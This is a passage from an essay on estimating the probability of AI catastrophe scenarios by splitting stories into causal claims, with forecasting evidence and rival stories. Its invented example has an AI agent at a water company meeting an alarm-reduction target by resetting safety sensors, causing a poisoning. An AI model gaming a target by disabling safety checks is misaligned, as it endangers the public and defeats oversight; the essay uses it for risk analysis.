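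The disclaimer left investors to decide for themselves whether the probability was 2% or 5%. A scenario can be called "not a prediction" whether its probability is 1% or 40%. Citrini did hint that the probability was low by saying it hoped to prepare readers for "left tail risks", financial jargon for unlikely bad outcomes, but a rough figure would have been more useful. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal saying the essay showed ignorance of basic economics. If Citrini had given a figure, such as 3%, the two firms could at least have found out how much they disagreed.

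### Taking a story apart

Readers can work out a rough figure themselves. Here is an invented accident in five sentences.

> In March 2029 a water company in Leeds puts an AI agent called Heron in charge of its treatment works. The managers tell Heron to reduce the number of safety alarms, because each one requires a call-out. Heron resets the sensors so that they ignore small faults. Dana, who used to check the readings by hand, retired at Christmas, and nobody has replaced her. On a hot Sunday in August a chlorine pump fails, no alarm sounds, and 3,000 people fall ill.

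The first step is to find out which details the argument needs. A simple test is to change a detail and see whether the accident still happens.

| Detail | Does the argument need it? |
|---|---|
| Leeds, March 2029, the name Heron | No |
| Heron can change safety settings by itself | Yes |
| Managers want fewer alarms | Yes, or some other target that Heron can meet in the same way |
| Heron resets the sensors | Yes, or it silences the alarms by another method |
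| Dana's retirement | No, but it does need a lack of independent checks |
| A chlorine pump, a hot Sunday | No, any dangerous fault would do |
| 3,000 people | No, only that many people fall ill |

A short list of causal claims remains. Each needs a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. The question also needs a defined scope, which here is one large water company over the next five years. The figures are made up.

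| Claim | Chance, given the claims above it | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The company lets an AI agent change safety settings without approval | 20% | 20% |
| Managers give it a target that it can meet by weakening alarms | 30% | 6% |
| It weakens the alarms instead of fixing the faults | 25% | 1.5% |
| A dangerous fault occurs before anybody notices | 20% | 0.3% |
| At least 100 people fall ill | 10% | 0.03% |

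The result is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. This is only a rough estimate, since doubling every figure in the middle column would raise it to about 1%. It also covers only one company and this one route to an accident. If 100 companies ran the same risk independently, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 3%. If they all bought the same agent and it failed everywhere at once, the chance could be as low as 0.03%, but people in a hundred towns would fall ill at the same time.

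The separate claims are more useful than the total because a reader can investigate them. Water companies, for example, know who is allowed to change their safety settings. Engineers could give an agent the same target in a simulated plant and count how often it tampers with the sensors.

The last step is to write the strongest rival story, one that accepts as much of the original as possible and changes its least plausible part. A story in which Heron is simply wise and kind would be easy to write, but it would be a weaker rival.

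> The same company gives Heron the same job and target. Within a week Heron resets the sensors and the alarms stop. A technician who tests the tap water every morning finds too little chlorine in three samples. The company restores the settings and locks them so only two engineers acting together can change them. In August the chlorine pump fails, the alarm sounds, and a repair crew replaces the pump before lunch.

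This version agrees with the first three claims but contradicts the fourth. A reader who learns that the company does test its water every day might lower the fourth claim's probability from 20% to 5%, which brings the overall probability below 1 in 10,000. This rival story also suggests the precaution of keeping the water tests out of the agent's control. A second rival story would have no AI, since human managers under pressure to cut costs can also switch off alarms. If they do so just as often, the original story is more about bad targets than about AI.

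Writers on AI catastrophe have published competing stories. *Success without dignity* describes people avoiding disaster even though danger is likely by default. The outcome depends on factors such as how accurately people reward AI systems during training. A pessimist would find this story much harder to dismiss than one in which the danger was imaginary.

Researchers have tested some parts of this exercise. They have scored many probability forecasts, and the results give good reason to distrust confident ones. If a person gives each of five successive claims a 90% chance, the implied chance of the whole plot is 59%. If claims given a 90% chance are true only 58% of the time, as they were for the national security officials, the chance of the whole plot is about 7%. The evidence on splitting a story into steps is less clear, because nobody knows whether the superforecasters were more accurate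 when they judged Carlsmith's premises or when they judged the outcome directly.

There is less evidence for writing a rival story. In the informal poll about AI arguments, counterarguments tended to lower people's estimates, but this doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate. Tetlock's experts became less accurate after imagining several futures, so anyone who writes a rival story should also check that the probabilities still add up to 100%. The experiments on fiction labels suggest that a disclaimer gives weak protection, though they didn't test the words "not a prediction".

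Marking the necessary details is only advice, and so is scenario scrutiny. Turner and Kokotajlo support scenario scrutiny with examples rather than an experiment, though an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Half of a group of policy writers could put their proposals through scenario scrutiny while the other half spent the same time revising as usual. Judges who didn't know which method each writer had used could then look for flaws in the proposals.
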